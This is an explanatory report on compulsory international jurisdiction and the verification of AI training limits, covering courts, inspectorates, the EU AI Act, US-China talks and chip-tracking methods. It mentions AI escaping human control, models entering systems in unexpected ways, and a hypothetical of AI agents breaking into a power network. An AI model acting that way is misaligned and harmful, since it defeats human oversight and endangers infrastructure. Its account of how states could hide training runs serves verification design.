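# Compulsory international jurisdiction and external verification of AI training commitments

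## What states accept when they accept outside review

An international court or tribunal has compulsory jurisdiction when it can hear a case at one state's request because the other state consented in advance. External verification means that another state or an international body checks whether a state is keeping a commitment. Governments have accepted both in some fields, usually with limits, and refused them in others. They face the same choice over AI training commitments, which are promises about how developers train AI models within a state's territory.

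States must settle their disputes peacefully, but they can choose how. They can negotiate, or ask a conciliator to recommend a settlement that neither side has to accept. They can also go to an arbitral tribunal or a court, whose decision binds both. A national court can summon anyone within its state's jurisdiction, whereas an international court can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented.

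### How a state gives its consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the principal court of the United Nations and decides legal disputes between states. Two states that already have a dispute can send it there by special agreement, a short treaty that defines the question for the judges, so each government knows what it is putting at risk. Less often, one state files a case with no basis for jurisdiction and the other agrees to let the court hear it.

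A state can also consent before any dispute exists. The narrowest way is a compromissory clause, a treaty article that sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. Some treaties, such as the Pact of Bogotá among American states, cover legal disputes of every kind between their parties. A state may also declare "at any time" under Article 36(2) of the ICJ Statute, known as the optional clause, that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) describes this arrangement as a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted compulsory jurisdiction over every party to the Statute, and the great powers, which preferred to decide case by case or treaty by treaty.

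Most of the Court's cases rest on advance consent. By Vermeer and Akande's count, states had brought 150 contentious cases (disputes between states, not requests for advice) up to 1 December 2019. They submitted 18 by special agreement. In 111 others, one state sued alone and relied on consent that the other had given earlier. Applicants invoked a compromissory clause in 59 of these cases, an optional-clause declaration in 53 and a general settlement treaty in 30, with some invoking more than one. An accused government may well refuse to sign a special agreement, but it cannot block a case that way if it has already consented.

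In *Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2021), Joan Donoghue, then President of the Court, told government lawyers that a state that accepts jurisdiction in advance gains the ability to sue but may be sued over something it never foresaw. She also explained how tightly a compromissory clause limits what the judges can decide. When Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Serbia over atrocities in the war of 1992–95, the only valid basis for the case was the clause in the Genocide Convention, so the Court could decide whether the acts amounted to genocide but could not rule on other breaches of international law, however grave. A clause of this kind in an AI agreement would let judges decide whether a state owed notice of a training run, but not whether the run was dangerous, unless the agreement had a rule about that too.

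Governments narrow their consent further with reservations, statements that exclude some disputes or duties from what they accept. A reservation also limits the claims a state can bring against others because of reciprocity, the rule that each side of a case may rely on the other side's reservations. If a state excludes disputes about military computing and later sues a rival over a military data centre, the rival can invoke the same exclusion to stop the case. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, includes this warning alongside its model clauses for reservations.

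### What a state might promise about AI training

In a training run, a developer feeds large amounts of data through a model while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can use the model without training it again, so a ruling issued years after a forbidden run may come too late to undo it.

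Developers train AI models on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that manufacturers first designed these chips for computer graphics, and that developers now use them both to train models and to run finished ones (inference). A building full of AI chips therefore does not prove that training is happening there. However, *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as typically long, intensive computation with fairly predictable power demand, usually in dedicated facilities. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

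A state could promise to keep training below a computation limit. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have an international authority monitor runs above 10^22. It would also ban runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model. Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. Those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them would also require licensing or monitoring above limits ranging from 10^22 to 10^25.

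A duty to notify is less demanding. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a system in which a developer notifies its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power checks that the developer has given notice before granting access. A treaty could make this an obligation between states by requiring each government to pass the notice on.

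The third example is a required test. A state could promise that no developer on its territory will train a model past an agreed point until the model has passed a specified safety test, such as one that checks whether it gives useful help with building a biological weapon. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes the use of specified safety tests among the claims that outsiders might verify. A reviewer would have more to judge here than under a computation limit, because someone has to decide whether the developer ran the test properly and whether the result counts as a pass.

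### A suspected training run in state B

An invented dispute makes the choices easier to compare. States A and B agree by treaty that each will notify the other before any training run above 10^26 FLOP begins on its territory. That threshold is higher than every licensing or monitoring threshold in *How to Catch a GPU* but lower than the highest of the proposed bans. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that newer models are now replacing, is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 of them about two months at that speed, and longer in practice.

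A has received no notice, but satellite images and records of electricity purchases lead it to suspect that a company in B has carried out such a run. B disputes the facts, saying that the chips were serving customers of existing models. It also argues on the law that, even if the company did train something, it made two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the second starting from the weights produced by the first, and neither reached the threshold. The treaty does not specify whether linked runs count as one.

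**A court** would help A most by answering the legal question. If A and B had both accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, A could sue without B's further agreement, and the Court would settle any dispute about its jurisdiction. A could ask for provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until judgment, such as an order that B preserve the data centre's records. The Court could then rule on whether two linked runs count as one. Its judgment would be final and would bind only A and B. Only states can be parties, so the case would concern B's failure to give notice, and the company would not be in court.

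The Court is weaker at establishing facts. It may call for documents, but if B refuses, the ICJ Statute provides only that the judges take formal note of the refusal. They may entrust an expert body with an enquiry, but to gather evidence on B's territory they must apply to B's government. If B stays away from the proceedings, the judges must still satisfy themselves that A's claim is well founded in fact and law, and satellite images might not be enough. By accepting such a court, B would give up the final say on what the treaty means and the option of keeping the dispute in diplomatic channels, but it could still keep most of its secrets.

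**An inspectorate** finds facts, so it could test B's claim that the chips were only serving customers. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, grants inspectors broad access on paper. Its safeguards article covers the agency's own projects and arrangements in which states have asked for safeguards. Under that article, inspectors are to have access "at all times to all places and data" and to people who work with the safeguarded material or equipment, as far as their task requires. The inspected state may send escorts if they do not delay the inspectors. Inspectors with similar powers over AI could check B's account against the data centre's logs and power records. They could tell A how much computation had gone into training, and another body could decide what "run" means.

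For B this would be the most intrusive kind of review. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic information, such as the location or number of chips, can reveal other strategically valuable information. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. B would still have to admit people chosen by the agency after consulting B, and then rely on their discretion. That is a lot to ask, because an AI company's weights and training methods are easier to copy than a reactor.

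**A committee that hears individuals** would do the least for A. It handles individual petitions, which are complaints that a person brings against a state before an international body. The UN Human Rights Committee hears them under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but only against states that have also joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. Its *General Comment No 33* (2008) sets out the procedure. The person must first exhaust the remedies available at home. The state then has six months to respond, and if it doesn't, the committee may treat well-supported allegations as true. The committee issues "views" on whether the state violated a right and what remedy it owes, and asks the state to report within 180 days on what it has done about them. The committee acknowledges that in this work it is not, as such, a judicial body, but it regards its views as authoritative.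 Europe goes further by letting individuals complain to a court.

B owed the missing notice to A, and nobody in B could claim it as a right under the Covenant. But an engineer whom B had jailed for revealing the run could complain that B had violated her own rights, and the committee's published findings might include evidence about the run. B would have to answer to an outside body for its treatment of her and would have a duty not to retaliate against her for complaining. Drafters of an AI treaty could also give individuals a right to complain about training itself, but they would first have to say whom an unreported run injures.

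A political body decides the consequences of a breach. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a policymaking body of 35 states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance, and the agency may suspend the state's membership privileges. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this sequence automatic in theory, but warns that the Director General has to deal with treacherous politics in practice.

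Court judgments can end up before a political body too. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a state must comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If it does not, the other side may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures "if it deems necessary". So A might win its case and still get no help from the Council, particularly if B or a close ally of B is one of the five permanent members, each of which has a veto. A political body offers A the best chance of imposing a serious penalty on B. But if B accepted the authority of such a body without having a veto, it would expose itself to penalties that other governments choose partly for their own reasons.

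Drafters can combine these forms of review in one treaty. The IAEA Statute provides for inspectors, a Board with powers to respond, and referral of unsettled disputes about the Statute's meaning to the ICJ. A and B could copy all or part of this. If they chose only a court, A might have a good legal argument about linked runs but no way to prove that both took place. Inspectors might supply that proof, but without a court A and B could go on arguing about whether the runs broke the treaty.

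### Consent that comes later

Suppose B wants the notification treaty but is not ready to accept a court's jurisdiction. It could delay its consent in two ways, which leave A in quite different positions.

B could join the treaty now and accept review later. The seven governments' handbook has a model clause under which a state declares, on joining, that it does not consider itself bound by the article on the ICJ, and it may withdraw that reservation whenever it likes. This is an opt-out, since the article binds every party except those that exclude it. The optional clause and the Optional Protocol are opt-ins, which bind only states that take a separate step to accept them, and a state can take that step decades after joining the main agreement. Iceland has been a member of the United Nations, and so a party to the ICJ Statute, since 1946, but its declaration under the optional clause dates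 from 26 February 2026 and keeps special limits for disputes about the law of the sea (Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Statute of the International Court of Justice*).

Or B could accept review at once but have its acceptance take effect later. The handbook's model declaration allows this by letting the state choose "immediately" or fill in a date after "as of". If B joined in 2027 and named 2032, A would already have B's consent and would only have to wait for it to take effect, whereas after an opt-out A would need a future government of B to accept review.

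States can attach conditions that limit either kind of consent. One of the handbook's other model clauses excludes disputes over events before a chosen date, which would let B permanently keep a 2029 run out of the Court's reach. Another excludes applicants that accepted the Court's jurisdiction only a few months before they sued, so A could not wait until it suspected something, deposit a declaration and file its case the next day. A third lets a state withdraw its declaration as soon as it gives notice. If B had used that wording, it could name 2032 and still withdraw in 2031, before the Court had heard anything.

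## What existing and proposed AI agreements say about outside review

Governments have addressed advanced AI through a Council of Europe treaty, European Union (EU) law and a series of understandings between the United States and China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, have drafted a much stricter agreement, which no state has adopted. Of these four, only the EU law lets an outside body make binding decisions today.

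| | Who can complain | Who decides | Binding? | Who can inspect | Security exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that are parties; individuals only at home | The states in dispute, with help from a conference of all parties | No | No international body | Defence falls outside; states may leave out national security |
| EU AI Act | Individuals and firms, to different authorities | The European Commission and national authorities, under the control of courts | Yes | The Commission and experts it appoints, for the largest models | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
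| US-China arrangements | Either government may alert the other | Nobody | No | Nobody | None announced |
| MIRI draft | States that are parties | The agreement's own agency | Yes | The agency's inspectors | No general exemption |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom, the EU and six smaller European states signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The treaty's duties take effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory had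 ratified it by the middle of 2025.

Parties to the convention agree to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures", and announces its choice in a declaration.

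Article 3 excludes most of what an AI training commitment would cover. National defence falls outside the convention. A party also "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The article names nobody to check whether an activity protects national security, so in practice each government decides for itself. The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training runs nearly always take place before the model is available to anyone.

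The rest is subject to light review. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done to apply the convention. The conference, made up of government representatives, can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help states reach a friendly settlement. Article 29 requires parties in dispute to seek a solution through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one state cannot take another to court unless the other agrees. Individuals have no right to complain to the conference. Each party must instead provide remedies at home and set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

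If states A and B from the earlier example had both ratified, B could answer A's suspicions by claiming that the run concerned national security or that the company had not released the model. A could then only raise the matter at the conference. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, but a government would hardly need a reservation to avoid scrutiny of its training runs.

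### Binding review inside the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, comes much closer to a duty to notify. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train such a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has extra duties to test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission decides.

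The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, including technical information about how a developer trained the model. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and for this it may require access through a programming interface or to the source code. These powers concern records and the model more than the training site. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers, and it gave developers another year to bring models already on the market into line.

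Several parties can start this process. A company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's developer. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a systemic risk. Any person who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, though that authority does not enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

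A developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, collectively known as the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If a member state fails to carry out its duties under the Act, such as setting up a supervisory authority, the Commission or another member state can sue it in the same court under the EU treaties. The judgment binds the government, and the Court can impose financial penalties if it does not comply.

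The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a contractor. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a system sold to both an army and a bank still has to meet the Act's requirements. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although its notification duty can apply earlier. A developer that never offers its model in the EU would largely escape the rules.

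EU governments could agree to this because they had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction as a condition of membership, long before anyone proposed an AI law. They did not have to decide whether to trust a new court when they negotiated the Act, and a qualified majority of governments, together with the European Parliament, could adopt it over the objections of a few. A member can escape the Court's jurisdiction only by leaving the EU and losing its place in the single market. The Commission also has leverage over foreign developers because they must follow the rules to sell in that market. The EU's founding treaties leave national security as each member's sole responsibility, so governments knew from the start that the Act would not cover their intelligence services.

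If A and B negotiated a treaty between themselves, they would have none of this to rely on. They would have to create the court's jurisdiction, the penalties and the reasons to stay in the agreement all at once.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started with a much smaller step, a first dialogue on AI that their officials held in September 2026 as part of regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a meeting in New York that month, US officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI-related incidents affecting national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on security policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, presented the idea as a move from opacity to greater transparency.

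President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at their summit in Washington in late September. Both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. However, they used different terms for the subject. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on a "China-US AI Dialogue", whereas the White House wrote of "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's account, which War on the Rocks also quotes, added that AI "must be kept under human control".

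The difference in wording could matter once something goes wrong. A government might argue that an accident with an ordinary AI system was not a "super intelligence" incident and so did not have to be reported. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an incident, which could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

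Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to a person involved in the talks and set out possible topics for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The account called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance. It also argued that the arrangement had to be more than a verbal promise and needed some consequence for failing to report. This is the closest either side came to discussing compliance, but it appeared on a media account and did not bind the Chinese government.

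Bessent gave the American view on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He confirmed the plan for a direct channel to report serious incidents and warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging testing practices would help each government judge its own companies' models, but would not entitle it to see the other's tests.

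Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted. Three days before the meeting, the United States had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, which did not help the mood. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

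After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change, because he had argued that regulation would hold back American companies. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when officials would negotiate them.

Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the written statements issued after the talks did not include this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An oral understanding can still influence military planners, but outsiders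 have no text they can use to judge a government's conduct.

The officials' dialogue was due to follow the summit. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave the date as 27 November. Both articles describe plans, so they don't establish whether the dialogue took place or produced an agreement.

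### What the incident channel lacks

The arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks points out, and they do not limit what either country may develop. War on the Rocks judges them instead as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. A channel could be useful for that purpose. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online on their own) broke into a Chinese power network from American servers, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But a government can easily abandon a voluntary measure, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

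The channel also depends on information that the governments may not have. Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, make this their main objection in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026). They write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The main federal testing centre for AI has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

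China's government, by contrast, has broad authority over technology companies and already requires safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Lee and Hedlin note that many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. An official in either country could therefore answer the hotline honestly but know too little to explain what had happened.

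If A and B had only an arrangement like this one, A could call B and ask about the suspected training run. B could refuse to answer without breaking any promise, and A would have no one else to turn to.

### The White House Accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with leading American AI companies and called it morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, independent external auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. A new federal unit, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates government policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

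On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that date how they will monitor whether models enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

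This gives outsiders some access to the companies, which the US-China channel does not. An auditor might discover a problem that the company had missed or preferred to ignore. But each company hires its own auditor, and the committee that reviews compliance belongs to its own board. Lee and Hedlin observe that the Accord also does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. An auditor could therefore find evidence of a dangerous training run without the US or Chinese government learning of it. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, who would have clear duties to report.

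Even so, the administration has gone further in writing than its public statements might suggest. VOA reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In the same week, he announced guardrails with Xi. He appears willing to make arrangements with companies and with Beijing as long as no international authority supervises them. Beijing talks more readily about wider international participation and human control. Neither government's summit statements provide for a court or inspectors.

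### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, calling on the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In such development, AI systems would carry out AI research themselves and might therefore improve much faster than they do now. The signatories asked for the ability to slow this process but left open when governments should use it.

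The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's reasoning. It found evidence that companies are moving towards full automation of AI research. In one experiment on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a similar time. Evidence of a general acceleration was mixed. Anthropic's own measurements suggested that its recent models were on a faster trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The claims that automation would bring serious risks and that pacing would be a good response rested more on argument than on measurement.

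IFP therefore recommends that governments identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have reason to move staff and computing power into safety research or into making existing AI more widely useful. In the meantime, the United States would use its dialogue with China to write common guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. It would also build a test data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

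This order would appeal to a government that is unsure about outside review, because it could help develop inspection methods now and decide later whether to let anyone use them on its territory. But A would have no right to inspect anything until B agreed, and a dangerous training run might happen before then.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans, until it can proceed safely. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk and asks for notification and safety work. It would forbid the run in B, which is a hundred times larger than the ban allows.

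The draft would require parties to place any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility that an international authority could monitor. That threshold is far below the 20,000 chips in the earlier example. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because these would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the FLOP limit. It has no general exemption for military programmes.

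If one state suspects another of cheating, it first asks for an explanation. It can then turn to the authority's Director-General, request a challenge inspection at short notice and bring the matter before the Executive Council. The draft leaves disputes to officials and member governments instead of judges. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, states may take "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military force. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording also found in nuclear treaties. But it must use that year to help the authority confirm that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards, and withdrawal does not protect it from the use of force.

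MIRI favours such strict controls partly because it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, as the *Summary* of its verification research explains. If that is right, a state that cheats once could cause a disaster that no later judgment or penalty can repair, so even a small risk of cheating justifies strict controls. MIRI also gives technical reasons for such broad coverage. If inspectors watched only very large data centres, a cheating developer could spread its training over many smaller ones. A promise to test models before release would not be enough either, because AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

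Only someone who shares much of MIRI's estimate of the danger can accept that reasoning, and President Trump does not share it. In Shenzhen he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements. IFP takes the risks more seriously but warns against slowing AI lightly, since more advanced systems could bring economic growth and new cures for diseases. It would limit specific kinds of research only when they cross a threshold, and would leave companies free to improve and spread most other uses of AI.

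Others doubt that rival powers would accept even a milder form of AI arms control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in remarks carried by The Straits Times, that such a treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". War on the Rocks gives several reasons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and great powers have shown little interest in new limits. Because AI has so many civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect and governments are reluctant to disclose what they can do. They are also unwilling to give up AI's military advantages before they know how large those advantages will be.

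MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for it does not yet exist. There has been some movement, with Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling in November for a ban on superintelligence and an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA. Technology is less of an obstacle than politics, at least for part of the proposal. MIRI says inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately with current technology, although remote monitoring of chips would need better protection against tampering by states.

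A government's strongest objection may be to the authority itself. B would have to admit inspectors to nearly every significant group of AI chips on its territory, including military ones, and trust them with what they saw. If it disagreed with their findings, it could appeal to the Executive Council, which might include rival governments, but the draft provides no independent court. If it left the agreement, it would have to give up the means to build powerful AI and might still be attacked. A smaller state that doubted the fairness of an authority led by the United States and China would have good reason to ask for an independent court before admitting inspectors.

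## What inspectors of AI training could check and what they would see

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the AI chips, estimate how much computation the chips performed, work out whether it was used to train a model or serve customers, and compare their findings with the developer's records. They could also interview staff. At each step they might learn something the inspected state wants to keep secret.

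*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how verification could work for activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, that draws on 18 interviews with specialists and was released before formal peer review. The proposed process would begin with declarations, in which the owners of large groups of chips report which chips they have and what they use them for.

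A state could then cheat in four ways. It could lie about a declared run, or declare a forbidden run honestly and hope nobody notices. It could use declared chips for undeclared work, or leave some chips out of its declaration. Inspectors need a way to check for all four, because a government that intends to cheat will choose the one least likely to be caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three that rely on equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer, once fully developed, could deal with all four kinds of cheating, so if one failed, inspectors would still have the others.

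| Layer | What exists now | What still needs work | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Partial versions on some chips, with known weaknesses | Chips that resist a government with physical access to them | Weights, data and training code, if the protection fails |
| Taps on the network between chips | Designs and early tools | Devices that can record the fastest connections, and software to interpret the traffic | Weights, training methods and customers' data |
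| Sensors for power and other physical signs | Ordinary electricity meters | A reliable way to infer computation, and secure computers for checking records | The rhythm of work at a site, including military work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Long-established programmes in other industries | Protection against a hostile government | Whatever employees know, especially training methods |
| Interviews with staff | Long practice in other fields | Ways to expose coordinated lying | The same |
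| National intelligence | Agencies that already do this work | Ways to share findings that other states will believe | Almost anything, since the inspected state sets no limits |

### The sites that could do the training

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed that the developer achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, the sum is:

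10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same sum gives very different answers for smaller sites and lower limits.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 35 hours |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 2 weeks |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years |

The suspected data centre in state B has 20,000 chips, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly five months at this rate. A site with 2,000 chips would need four years, and few developers would wait that long for a model that would be out of date by then. Inspectors under the treaty between A and B could therefore concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips. MIRI's draft sets a lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, so its inspectors would also have to cover the site with 2,000 chips. The figures also help explain why that draft requires monitoring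 of anything larger than 16 chips.

A sensible measure of success is how much a forbidden training run is delayed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that verification and enforcement together should make such a run take more than 100 times longer. For a run that would otherwise take 29 days on 100,000 chips, this means leaving the violator with fewer than 1,000 chips, so that the run would take about eight years.

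It is uncertain how large a hidden site must be for outsiders to detect it. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres may work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a figure equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, but this rests on a single analysis and does not establish the smallest site that outsiders could detect. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have paid too little attention to deliberate concealment. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months, so A would have to find it well before then.

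A site's size is a poor guide if a developer can divide a run among several sites. Fifty sites with 2,000 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 100,000, and could also finish in 29 days if they lost no time exchanging data. Long-distance connections do slow the work down in practice, but the slowdown is shrinking as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could combine groups of around 5,000 chips for a large run, so they advise inspectors to track the chips and not rely on spotting the buildings.

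### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that produce the most advanced chips. An international registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and whenever it changes hands. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against the registry and install cameras to show whether anyone removed chips between visits. But companies had sold millions of AI chips before anyone proposed such a registry, and inspectors would have to trace those through company records, national intelligence and informants.

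A chip could also help show where it is. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The method shows only a rough location, so a government may prefer it to on-site inspection. It fails if someone extracts the key, because another device can then sign replies in the chip's place.

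In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that sufficiently secure features of this kind were at least two years away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines several measures that could be ready in about a year, including location checks. It also considers how to check who uses exported chips and for what. The paper is mainly meant to help the United States enforce its export controls, with exporters or accredited auditors doing some of the work, but it notes that the same methods could help to monitor an AI agreement. The methods would be harder to secure under a treaty, because a government can take many chips apart in its own laboratories until it finds a weakness, whereas smugglers want to keep a chip working and avoid attention.

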